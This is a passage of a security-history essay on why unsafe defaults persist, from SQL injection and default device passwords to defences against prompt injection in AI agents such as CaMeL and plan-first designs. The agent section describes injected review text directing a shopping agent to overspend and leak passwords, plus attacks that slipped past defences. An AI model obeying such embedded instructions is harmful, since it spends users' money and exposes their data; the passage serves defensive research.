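Java programmers already had a simpler way to do this. JavaSoft's *JDBC Guide*, taken from a book due out in spring 1997, describes "prepared statements" that can have input parameters. The database compiled these statements in advance, and Java's documentation recommended them largely because they were faster for commands that a program ran many times. A programmer with a query to run once had little apparent reason to use them. The fix for SQL injection was therefore available before the attack was widely known, but it was presented mainly as a way to improve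 performance.

People who followed security closely were exposed too. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, February 2000) describes using SQL to attack wwwthreads, the web forum software at a well-known security site.

### PHP's functions and magic quotes

Many people who built their first website around 2000 used PHP, a free programming language, with the free database MySQL. PHP's original MySQL functions, such as `mysql_query`, took the whole command as one string and could not send the values separately, so tutorials on these functions taught people to build commands by joining strings.

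MySQL introduced prepared statements only in June 2004, according to CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), so the fix was not available to everyone from the start. Java programmers could use it in 1997, but most PHP programmers had to wait about seven more years or find an add-on library that imitated it.

In the meantime they relied on escaping, marking special characters so that the database treats them as text. Joined queries needed this even without an attacker, because the apostrophe in a name like O'Brien would break them. PHP tried to automate this with a feature called magic quotes, which was on by default and put a backslash before every quotation mark in data from visitors.

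Magic quotes protected some beginners who had never heard of SQL injection, but Phrack had already shown why this kind of protection fails. Microsoft's older IDC pages automatically doubled quotation marks, and rain.forest.puppy got around that by attacking a field that held a number. Numbers in SQL don't have quotation marks around them, so the attacker doesn't need to type a quotation mark. If a program joins the visitor's input to `WHERE id =`, the input `5 OR 1=1` makes the query match every row in the table.

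The feature caused ordinary bugs as well. Names like O'Brien appeared on pages as O\'Brien. Each server's owner could switch magic quotes on or off, so programs had to work with either setting. Some developers stripped the backslashes out again and lost whatever protection they gave.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | MySQL adds prepared statements in a test release |
| July 2004 | PHP 5 includes `mysqli`, a new set of MySQL functions that supports them |
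| June 2009 | PHP 5.3 deprecates magic quotes |
| March 2012 | PHP 5.4 removes magic quotes |
| June 2013 | PHP 5.5 deprecates the original MySQL functions |
| December 2015 | PHP 7 removes them |

PHP's developers corrected another dangerous default much faster. As *The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem* (2026) recounts, PHP 3 came out in June 1998 with `register_globals` switched on. This setting turned anything in a web request into a program variable, so a visitor could sometimes set values the programmer thought were private. The developers switched it off by default in April 2002. Some old sites stopped working until their owners changed the code or turned the setting back on, but new installations were safer immediately.

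PHP had no similar switch for joined queries. Its developers could only withdraw the old functions, which they did more than eleven years after releasing the replacement. Even that didn't end the habit of joining queries, because the new `mysqli_query` function also accepts a complete command as one string. A programmer updating an old site could change the function names, leave every joined query as it was, and have a working site that was still open to injection.

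### Copied tutorials and generated code

Tommi Unruh and colleagues studied how this habit spreads in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017). They took vulnerable examples from a few PHP tutorials that ranked highly in web searches, turned them into search patterns, and looked for similar code in 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub. They found 117 vulnerabilities that closely resembled the tutorials' code.

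That is a small number for so many projects. The method would miss programmers who learned to join strings from a tutorial but wrote their own query, and it could also count similar code that was written independently. The study is better evidence that flawed examples reach real software than of how much harm they cause.

A larger study found more copying of forum code, though it covered cryptography and other security functions in Android apps, not SQL. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Felix Fischer and colleagues, 2017) compared code from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow with 1.3 million apps. It found security-related snippets from the forum in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. People usually copy code to get something working, and insecure code often works until someone attacks it.

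Language models learned to program from the same kind of public code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub's Copilot on 89 programming tasks in which a security mistake was likely, some of which required a database query. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. Veracode, which sells code-security tools, tested over 100 models in 2025 and reported that they avoided SQL injection in about 80% of the relevant tasks. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, in only about 14%.

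Both tests are too old to describe the current models. The gap between the two flaws is still informative, because the same models wrote all the code. A likely explanation is that public code now contains many parameterised queries for models to imitate, while the safe way to put text on a web page varies more with the context. If so, models learned programmers' improved habits along with the old ones that remained. But a coding agent that gets one query in five wrong can still write many vulnerable queries in a day.

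### Libraries that made the safe form easier

Prepared statements alone asked programmers to write an extra line for a benefit they couldn't see. Object-relational mappers gave them a better bargain. These libraries let a program treat database rows as ordinary objects, and they became popular with web frameworks such as Ruby on Rails (2004) and Django (2005). In Django, a programmer can find a user like this:

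```
User.objects.get(name=name)
```

The library writes the SQL and passes the name as a parameter. Programmers chose such libraries mainly because they saved typing and worked with several databases. The libraries also protected programmers from injection, even beginners who had never heard of it, and made the safe form easier to write than joined strings. Most of them still let a programmer write raw SQL for an unusual report or a slow query, and the programmer can again make the mistake of joining input into the query string.

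No study in this history separates the effect of these libraries from that of better training, automatic code checks and firewalls. There is some evidence from a related problem that such libraries help. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking by a software security non-profit, says that standardised frameworks for logging users in seem to be reducing authentication failures. Standard database libraries have probably had a similar effect on SQL injection.

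### MOVEit and the call to eliminate the flaw

MOVEit Transfer is a Progress Software program that organisations use to exchange large or confidential files. In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p began using an SQL injection flaw in it to steal data. Progress patched three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). The article also cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected. Many of the victims had never used MOVEit, but a supplier that held their data had.

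This commercial software, made to protect files in transit, still had the flaw nearly 25 years after the Phrack article. On 25 March 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the FBI responded with a joint alert urging manufacturers to remove the whole class of flaw from their products (CISA, 2024). The agencies asked senior executives to order a formal review of their companies' code, and customers to ask suppliers whether they had done one.

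CISA and the FBI rejected input filtering as the main defence because it is brittle, hard to enforce across a large product and often easy to bypass. They recommended using parameterised queries throughout, with development libraries that make them the default and an automatic check of every proposed code change. They also noted that others had classed SQL injection as an "unforgivable" vulnerability since at least 2007.

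A library's default matters more than another reminder to programmers. If an application has 500 database queries and its programmers remember to use parameters 99% of the time, about five queries will be open to attack, and an attacker may need only one. If the library uses parameters automatically and the company's checks reject queries built by joining strings, a programmer has to make a deliberate effort to write a vulnerable query.

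In SANS's *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), a newsletter item from a security training organisation, an editor calls SQL injection the "least necessary" vulnerability and says it survives because companies prefer to ship quickly. According to Zorz's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), CISA reached a similar view in its August 2026 review of vulnerabilities, attributing the survival of such old mistakes to organisational culture rather than technical difficulty.

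The flaw lasted for decades because each developer had to know about the fix and choose it again for every query, while the unsafe version passed every normal test. Culture was also part of the reason, but David's kind of lock-in explains very little. A programmer could change one query without retraining anyone, replacing the database or waiting for other companies. By 2004 the fix was available for the most popular free database as well as the commercial ones, and it was complete for ordinary values.

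### How common the flaw is now

Two well-known rankings from 2025 seem to disagree about whether SQL injection is getting better or worse. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, it rose from third place to second, behind cross-site scripting. In the OWASP ranking, the wider category of injection fell from third to fifth. A December 2025 post signed Joe, on a mailing list about the MITRE ranking, counts SQL injection among five weaknesses that were on the 2009 list and are still there.

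The two lists measure different things. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, bases its list on published vulnerability records. It used 39,080 this time, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). More records can mean more flaws, but also more researchers looking for them or more small projects reporting them. OWASP collected test results for over 2.8 million applications and calculated the share that had each weakness at least once. It describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact.

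SQL injection's rise in MITRE's list is also less alarming than it looks. It moved up one place because out-of-bounds write, a memory error, dropped from second to fifth. Three kinds of buffer overflow, a closely related error, entered the list with no rank for the previous year, which suggests that a change in classification moved some out-of-bounds write records to other categories.

Attackers don't use the flaw especially often either. MITRE links SQL injection to four vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It links 20 to operating-system command injection, a similar mistake in which input becomes part of a shell command, although that weakness ranks only ninth. On this evidence, SQL injection has become fairly rare in tested applications, but there is so much software that GCVE's vulnerability database still has 28,615 records that refer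 to it.

One of those rare flaws can still do great damage. In August 2026 CISA added a vulnerability in Metabase, a tool for analysing company data, to its catalogue. *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the vulnerability gave attackers administrator access without a login, and that they were exploiting it before a patch existed. The following month, *Hackers exploit SQL injection flaw to steal patient data* (Markovic, 2026) reported the theft of Polish patients' names, national identity numbers and contact details from the medical software company Qbusoft.

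Metabase automatically patched the copies it hosted for customers, but organisations that ran their own had to install the update themselves. Mathspace, an education company in Sydney, was one of the victims. iTnews' *Late patching of Metabase SQLi bug claims Sydney's Mathspace* attributes the breach to late patching and says it exposed data on more than a million students, staff and parents.

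## Default passwords and other factory settings that were reversed

A factory password should be easier to change than the habit of concatenating SQL strings, because one manufacturer chose the password, while programmers everywhere shared the habit and no company could have switched it off. Yet makers of cameras, routers and industrial controllers kept shipping the same password in every unit for years after criminals began collecting these passwords. Software vendors have reversed other dangerous factory settings, in one case within a year of the attack that prompted the change.

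### Why every unit had the same password

A manufacturer that gives every camera the password `admin` can install the same software image on all of them. It can print the password in the manual, and its support staff can give it to anyone who loses the manual. Giving each camera its own password takes an extra step on the assembly line and a matching label. If the factory mixes up the labels, customers return the cameras because they can't log in.

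*Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) describes unique passwords as fairly easy to implement and adequate against attacks that rely on known defaults. But if they add 10 cents to the cost of each camera, a manufacturer that makes a million cameras pays $100,000 and probably sells no more than before, because buyers in a shop can't see the difference.

The owner bears some of the risk, since a stranger with the password could watch through the camera. Other people bear the rest, as they do with telnet on home routers.

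### Mirai

Mirai was malware that turned internet-connected devices into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one operator's control. Its operators mostly used it to flood websites and networks with traffic until they stopped responding. Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed its first seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, using internet scans, attack records and more than 1,000 malware samples.

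A device infected with Mirai contacted random internet addresses, looking for telnet servers. When it found one, it tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62. If one worked, it sent the address and login to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began searching too. If a machine's login was on the list, ten guesses had about a 16% chance of including it, so infection would take about six such attempts on average. The list included `xc3511` for a Chinese video recorder, `1111` for a Xerox printer and a blank password for one make of camera.

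Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. In September the botnet stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. It briefly reached 600,000 in late November, but by then some versions also exploited a flaw in home routers, so default passwords don't explain the whole peak.

On 21 September 2016, the Mirai botnet hit the website of security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, among the largest attacks on record at the time. A month later, attacks on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at PlayStation and other gaming services, and hit Dyn's other customers by accident. The most frequent target was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, with 616 attacks.

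Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. The owner of a hijacked router in Bogotá had little reason to notice the infection, and American regulators had no authority over the device. Internet providers were in a better position to help. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5% between September and February, which the researchers took as a sign that some providers had intervened.

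### Laws against shared passwords

California acted first, when its governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) two years after the attack on Krebs. The law took effect more than a year later and requires connected devices to have reasonable security features. Under the password clause in the California Legislature's *2018 California Code* (2018), a device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this standard if each unit has its own password or the user must create a new login before first use.

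The UK introduced a voluntary code of 13 guidelines in 2018 and later made three of them compulsory. Manufacturers must avoid universal or easily guessable passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state how long they will provide updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces these rules and says in its guidance, *Regulations*, that it will take a pragmatic approach to breaches.

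The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader and covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but most of their other duties start only on 11 December 2027.

| Place | Start date | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2020 | A unique password or a new login before first use counts as reasonable security |
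| United Kingdom | 29 April 2024 | No universal or easily guessable default passwords |
| Australia | 4 March 2026 | No universal default passwords |
| European Union | 11 December 2027 | Secure configuration by default, with no specific rule on passwords |

Australia's rules exempt devices made before the start date, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices*. The UK's rules do apply to stock that was already in warehouses and shops, and manufacturers warned that they might have to scrap some of it. Neither country's rules change the password on a camera that someone has already installed.

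The US federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, tried persuasion. In November 2023, attackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps took over industrial controllers made by Unitronics at American water facilities. They used default logins and left a political message on the screens. WaterISAC (2023), a security information service for water utilities, reported that investigators had confirmed cases in several states after the first at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) told operators to ensure the controllers no longer used the default password, "1111".

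Less than three weeks later, CISA's *How Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023) urged manufacturers to stop shipping products with default passwords. Compliance was voluntary, but the alert put the responsibility on the companies that could fix every new unit. The UK's law would not have helped here, because it covers only consumer products.

### Weak evidence on compliance and effect

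The best figures on compliance come from just before the UK deadline. Researchers approached 394 manufacturers of connected products for *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), but only 33 took part. Of these, 52% had met the password rule for all their products. A separate check of public information on 70 companies found that 46% complied at least partly. The survey probably overstates compliance, since some companies declined to take part for fear of revealing that they were breaking the rules.

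Manufacturers generally found the password rule straightforward, so compliance may have improved since, though no published figure confirms this. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reported that the testing firm SafeShark found 92 of 124 products in breach soon after the deadline, but the problems it described were missing contact details and update periods. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* counts more than 100 product assessments without giving the share that passed.

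Companies in the UK can face fines of £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So far the regulator, OPSS, has preferred advice to fines. None of the enforcement actions it published for October 2025 to March 2026 falls under the connected-product law. They concern building products, toys and children's foaming soap. California's law is weaker as written. It specifies no penalties and doesn't let consumers sue, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's article *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law*.

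More recent evidence suggests that shared passwords have become uncommon on popular devices. In January 2025, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues bought six of Amazon's bestselling smart devices in the Netherlands and found that none had a shared factory password (*Am I Just Dumb?*, 2026). One printer had a PIN unique to the unit, and most of the others relied on an online account that the owner creates. They also report that only 4.7% of 170 devices with documentation came with a default password.

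The laws may be partly responsible, since a company that sells the same camera everywhere has good reason to follow the strictest rule. But manufacturers were also moving to phone apps and online accounts for other reasons. A bestseller list also leaves out cheap, obscure brands, and neither figure has an equivalent from before the laws.

Van Harten and colleagues also tested government advice to change default passwords. They gave it to 28 people, who each tried to follow it on three of the devices. None of the 84 attempts reached such a password, because the devices had none. In 50 attempts people found the password for their online account instead, and in 49 of those they concluded that they had followed the advice. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) still calls changing the default login one of the easiest and most practical defences. That is good advice for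 someone with an old camera who knows where to find the setting, but most people can't tell whether it applies to them.

Attackers still try the old default passwords. ICAEW's *New laws to bolster smart device security* cites an experiment in which the consumer group Which? recorded 2,684 attempts to guess a weak default password on five devices in one week.

### The Windows XP firewall

Mirai exploited a weakness that desktop software makers had already dealt with. Microsoft released Windows XP in October 2001 with a firewall that could block unrequested connections from the internet, but it was normally off. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in a Windows service that listened for such connections. Microsoft had released a fix almost four weeks earlier, but many people hadn't installed it.

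Microsoft first ran a campaign asking customers to turn the firewall on. That autumn it announced that it would turn the firewall on by default, and it did so in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP. In the meantime, another worm, Sasser, had spread through a different Windows service that the firewall would also have protected.

The new default interfered with programs that wait for incoming connections, such as game servers and remote administration tools. Microsoft published a list of about 50 affected programs. When a program first tried to accept connections, Windows prompted the user to choose whether to keep blocking it, and administrators could set company-wide exceptions. Companies could also delay automatic delivery of the update for up to eight months while they tested their own software.

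Microsoft's malware removal tool later cleaned computers with Service Pack 2 less often than those with earlier versions of XP. This difference can't be attributed to the firewall alone, because the update contained many other protections and people who install updates may be more careful in general. But a worm like Blaster must reach a listening service to infect a computer, and the firewall blocked that route even on computers without the latest fix.

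### MongoDB and the ransom attacks

Early versions of the MongoDB database accepted connections from any network and did not require a password. This was convenient when the database and the application ran on different machines, but anyone on the internet could read or delete the data if no firewall blocked them.

In early 2012 a developer asked for a safer default in MongoDB. In 2014 MongoDB changed its official Linux packages so that a new database accepted connections only from the same computer. People who installed it in other ways, or who kept an old configuration, were still exposed. In July 2015 John Matherly, who runs the internet search engine Shodan, counted about 30,000 MongoDB databases that were open to anyone.

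Around the end of 2016, attackers began deleting the contents of exposed MongoDB databases and leaving notes that demanded payment in bitcoin. They hit more than 25,000 databases within weeks. Many of the attackers had kept no copy of the data, so paying them didn't bring it back. MongoDB 3.6, released in late 2017, moved the local-only default into the database program itself, so the setting no longer depended on the installation package.

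Local-only access breaks any setup in which several machines share a database, including the replicated clusters that large customers use. Administrators could restore network access by listing the addresses on which the database should listen, or by choosing a single option that made it listen on all of them. MongoDB still didn't require passwords, so an administrator who chose that option and did nothing else again left the database exposed to the network without a password.

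The change didn't end the attacks. In July 2020 the news site ZDNet reported that one attacker had left ransom notes on 22,900 MongoDB databases, nearly half of those reachable online. That count includes both old installations and new ones that someone had opened deliberately, so it can't show how many owners the safer default protected.

### Macros in Office files from the internet

Macros are small programs inside Office documents that businesses use to automate reports and forms. Criminals also use them to install malware. The danger was obvious by March 1999, when the Melissa virus used a Word macro to email itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book.

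For most of the next two decades, Office disabled macros when a document opened but offered a button to enable them. Attackers added text to the document telling the reader to click it. From 2016, administrators could block macros across their organisation in files from the internet, but the setting was off by default.

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to these files. When Office finds the label on a file with macros, it now shows a warning with no button to enable them. Macro files that a company creates and keeps on its own computers are unaffected.

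Microsoft began the rollout that spring but withdrew it in early July after complaints. Some companies kept their templates on websites or shared storage that Windows treated as part of the internet, and people found the instructions for unblocking a trusted file confusing. Microsoft rewrote the instructions and resumed the rollout later that month. Users can still remove the label in a file's properties, and administrators can approve particular folders or signed macros.

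Proofpoint, which sells email security, reported that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of shortcuts and container files, such as disk images, rose by nearly 175%. Files inside some containers did not inherit the label that triggered the block. Most of the drop came before the new default had reached many users, so attackers were probably switching methods in response to the announcement and to another change in January 2022, when Microsoft disabled an older kind of Excel macro.

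### Public storage on Amazon S3

Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. Unlike in the other cases, the default was already safe before 2023, because new buckets were private, but customers could easily open one to outsiders by mistake. S3 had two overlapping systems of permissions, and one of the options, "authenticated users", included anyone with an Amazon Web Services account.

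Several leaks in 2017 made the problem widely known. That June, researchers found that a contractor for the Republican Party had left data on nearly 200 million American voters in a public Amazon storage bucket. In November 2018 Amazon introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any permission that would make files public. It was on by default for buckets that customers created through Amazon's website, but not for those that their programs created.

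Amazon extended its default block on public access to all new buckets in April 2023, after about four months' notice. Scripts that created a bucket and immediately made its files public, for example to host a website, stopped working until their owners added a step to turn the block off first. Existing buckets kept their settings, so websites already running were unaffected, but buckets already exposing data stayed open. The effect of the change is hard to measure from outside because a scan finds old and new buckets together.

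### When vendors reverse a default

The delays varied widely. They are only approximate, because each depends on which event counts as the first clear warning.

| Default | Clear public warning | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP firewall off | Blaster, August 2003 | August 2004 | 1 year |
| MongoDB open to any network | Request from a developer, early 2012 | 2014 for Linux packages, late 2017 for the program | 2 to 6 years |
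| S3 buckets easy to expose | Leaks in 2017 | April 2023 | Nearly 6 years |
| Shared device passwords in the UK | Mirai, September 2016 | April 2024 | 7½ years |
| Office macros one click away | Melissa, March 1999 | July 2022 | 23 years |

In each of the four software cases, one company could change the default for everyone who installed the next version or created a new bucket. No single company could do this for connected devices. A manufacturer that gave up shared passwords had to pay for the change on its own, while its rivals' devices could still be used to attack the same websites. Legislators could impose the cost on all manufacturers at once, but only for products sold in their own territory.

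Vendors usually changed a default after it had caused visible harm, and they could point to that harm when customers complained that the change broke their software. Blaster infected Microsoft's own customers, and the S3 leaks put Amazon's name in headlines even when a customer had made the mistake. Mirai's harm was just as visible, but headlines about outages at Netflix or Twitter did little damage to a camera brand that few people had heard of. For companies like that, fines substitute for the pressure of bad publicity, provided that regulators impose them.

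Every vendor also let customers restore the old behaviour, which made the change acceptable to those who depended on it. These options carry a security risk, as the open MongoDB databases of 2020 suggest. The safest ones let a customer allow only what they need, such as one program through the Windows firewall or one signed macro. MongoDB's option to listen on every address was much broader.

Even under these conditions, reversal can be slow. Microsoft controlled Office throughout, the harm was plain by 1999, and it could have offered exceptions at any time, yet it waited more than two decades to change the default. Visible harm isn't always necessary, since MongoDB changed its Linux packages more than two years before the ransom attacks. The vendor eventually acted in all these cases, so we can't tell from them how often vendors in the same position leave a bad default alone.

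The Office case suggests that a default is also harder to change when the change would interrupt more legitimate work. Few home users of Windows XP needed to accept connections from strangers, but many businesses relied on macros. Microsoft eventually blocked macros only in files from the internet, which spared most files that companies made for themselves. Amazon likewise limited its change to new buckets. A vendor upsets far fewer customers if it can block the dangerous use without blocking the ordinary one.

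## Safer agent designs and why few products use them

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. A programmer can close an SQL injection hole by rewriting one query, so the name may lead readers to expect an equally simple fix for agents.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that comparing the two is dangerous. A database engine treats commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can keep them apart whatever a visitor types. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system prompts a model to score a CV that contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate, both the prompt and the hidden instructions influence the prediction.

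Developers can train a model to put the user's instructions first, and they can mark outside text as data or scan it for attacks. In a post, David C described these methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one, and thought that prompt injection might never be completely fixed. The post calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler by changing how it received permissions, but an agent's developer has to assume that some attacks will work and limit the damage. The post offers a simple rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that has just read anonymous reviews couldn't spend the user's money.

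This rule puts the protection in the harness and not in the model. A harness can have something close to a parameterised query.

### One purchase, several designs

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy the best-reviewed headphones under $200 and email the seller the delivery address. One review contains an instruction for AI assistants to order a $2,000 pair and send the buyer's saved passwords to a stranger. In the standard loop, this attack can make the agent take any action its tools allow.

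In the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model has the tools but never sees the reviews, while a quarantined model reads the reviews but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them:

1. The privileged model asks for the reviews. The controller fetches them and stores them under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model sees only that name, and asks the quarantined model to pick a product from `$VAR1`.
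3. The controller gives the quarantined model the real text and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model orders `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the product.

The malicious instruction reaches only a model that has no tools. The controller can safely pass an answer back to the privileged model if the answer comes from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative", because the controller can check it against that list.

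Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that an attacker can still change the details of a planned action. When the quarantined model looks for the seller's email address on the product page, a malicious review can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends one email, as planned, but the buyer's home address goes to the attacker.

Their solution was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explained for developers. CaMeL separates control flow (which actions run, and in what order) from data flow (where the values in those actions come from). The privileged model starts by writing the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the headphones, it might look like this:

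```
products = shop.search("headphones", max_price=200)
reviews  = shop.get_reviews(products)
choice   = quarantined_model("Which do reviewers like best?",
                             products, reviews)
shop.buy(choice, deliver_to=user.address)

page     = shop.get_page(choice)
contact  = quarantined_model("Find the seller's email address", page)
send_email(to=contact, text=user.address)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs this program and tags every value with its origin and who may read it. Strangers can write on the product page, so the interpreter treats `page` as untrusted. It also treats `contact` as untrusted because it comes from `page`. A policy for `send_email` can then block an email to an untrusted address or ask the user to confirm the address.

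But `choice` also depends on strangers' text, so an equally strict policy for `shop.buy` would block the purchase the user asked for. Somebody has to decide that reviews may influence which product the agent buys but not where it sends private information.

Some tasks don't need a model to read the reviews. If the user asks for the highest-rated headphones, the program can sort the products by average rating, though fake five-star ratings could still distort the result.

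| Design | What chooses the next action after the reviews arrive | What a malicious review can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | The model that has just read them | Add any action that the tools allow |
| Two models | A model that sees only placeholder names | Change the product or the email address |
| CaMeL | A program written in advance | Change the same values, unless a policy blocks their use |
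| Fixed program without model calls | A program written in advance | Nothing through its text |

CaMeL's program resembles a parameterised query because its structure is complete before any outside text arrives. But while a database takes a value literally, the quarantined model has to interpret the text, which can cause it to return the wrong value.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

CaMeL's designers, some of whom had also built the AgentDojo benchmark, wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" it. Later tests also found that CaMeL stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, but their estimates of how much it reduces an agent's usefulness differ.

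CaMeL's worst result comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival defence. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), who also present a competing system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but succeeded in only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half its success rate with the policies off. Much of the loss therefore came from the policies rather than from planning in advance.

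*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable test of CaMeL, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. The test used newer models and left the policies off, and one of CaMeL's designers was on the team. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Stronger models write better programs, so this loss may continue to shrink.

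On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks all exploited the handover between agents. In the shopping example, the main agent might paste a summary of the reviews into its request to a separate email agent. The email agent treats that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model would read the attacker's text as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request, like a parameterised query, into an instruction and a set of named values that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. After this change, no attack succeeded.

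These tests mostly used fixed attacks, which can make a weak defence look strong. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, using only how often earlier versions had succeeded as feedback. A filter called PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks got through. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, because it doesn't depend on recognising attacks, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

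CaMeL's protection has limits even when it works as designed. Garby and colleagues describe a banking task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that was fixed in advance but could call whichever tool the file named. This recreated the open loop, and two attacks succeeded.

They also found that CaMeL's tags can miss a leak. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag the flag as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists such side-channel leaks as one of three gaps to close before companies use the system. The other two are manipulated output and the system's complete trust in the user's first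 request, which may contain text pasted from elsewhere.

### Plan-first web agents

Websites are a harder setting than AgentDojo, where every tool has a name and a known effect. Piet and colleagues nevertheless call ReAct the wrong default for web agents. In their plan-first design, compile-and-execute, the model writes a program from the user's request and a description of the site's functions. While writing, it can test the program on invented data and revise it as often as necessary.

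Six annotators examined the tasks in WebArena to find out how many could work this way. For each task, they asked whether someone could write the program in advance from the request and a complete, trusted interface to the site.

| Judgement | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program is enough | Add the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to the cart | 699 (81%) |
| A fixed program needs isolated model calls | Find the reviews that mention a given feature | 161 (19%) |
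| The agent has to make a new plan along the way | Read my emails and complete all the action items in them | 0 |

The annotators wrote the last example themselves because they found no such task in WebArena. The total of 860 is larger than the benchmark's 812 tasks, probably because a task involving two sites counts once for each. A fixed program was enough for 91% of the GitLab tasks but for only 2 of the 23 Wikipedia tasks, which usually require reading an article.

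These figures show what might be possible, not how well a plan-first agent performs. Piet and colleagues didn't run an agent, so they didn't test whether a model could write the 860 programs or whether the programs would work. One annotator labelled each site's tasks first and the group then agreed on the final labels, so there is no measure of how often people labelling separately would have agreed.

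The assumption of complete interfaces matters even more. WebArena's forum software, Postmill, offers programs only 16 operations, which are enough for 33% of its 129 tasks. The annotators judged that a fixed program could do all 129 if the interface were complete. GitLab has hundreds of operations, but some tasks still require its web pages. Piet and colleagues treat this gap as their main finding and conclude that secure web agents need better interfaces more than better models.

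Developers could fill the gap with functions that operate the site through a browser, but they would have to update them whenever the site changed. They could also have a model write these functions, but the model might read live pages to learn how the site works, and a malicious review could cause it to hide an extra request inside the function that fetches reviews. The agent would then run that function in every later purchase, even if the program for that purchase was safe.

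Programs written in advance also handle unexpected problems badly. If the user types "furnture", a fixed program may search for that word, find nothing and stop, while a ReAct agent would notice and correct the spelling. A plan-first agent could ask about unclear requests before it starts, include code for retrying, or run several versions of a harmless search. These fixes take extra work and don't cover problems that nobody expected.

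*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent meant to work without site interfaces. It works through the screen, so its plan contains steps such as "find the cookie notice", and a quarantined model supplies the button's position when the plan runs. Because each plan has to allow for whatever might appear, the plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

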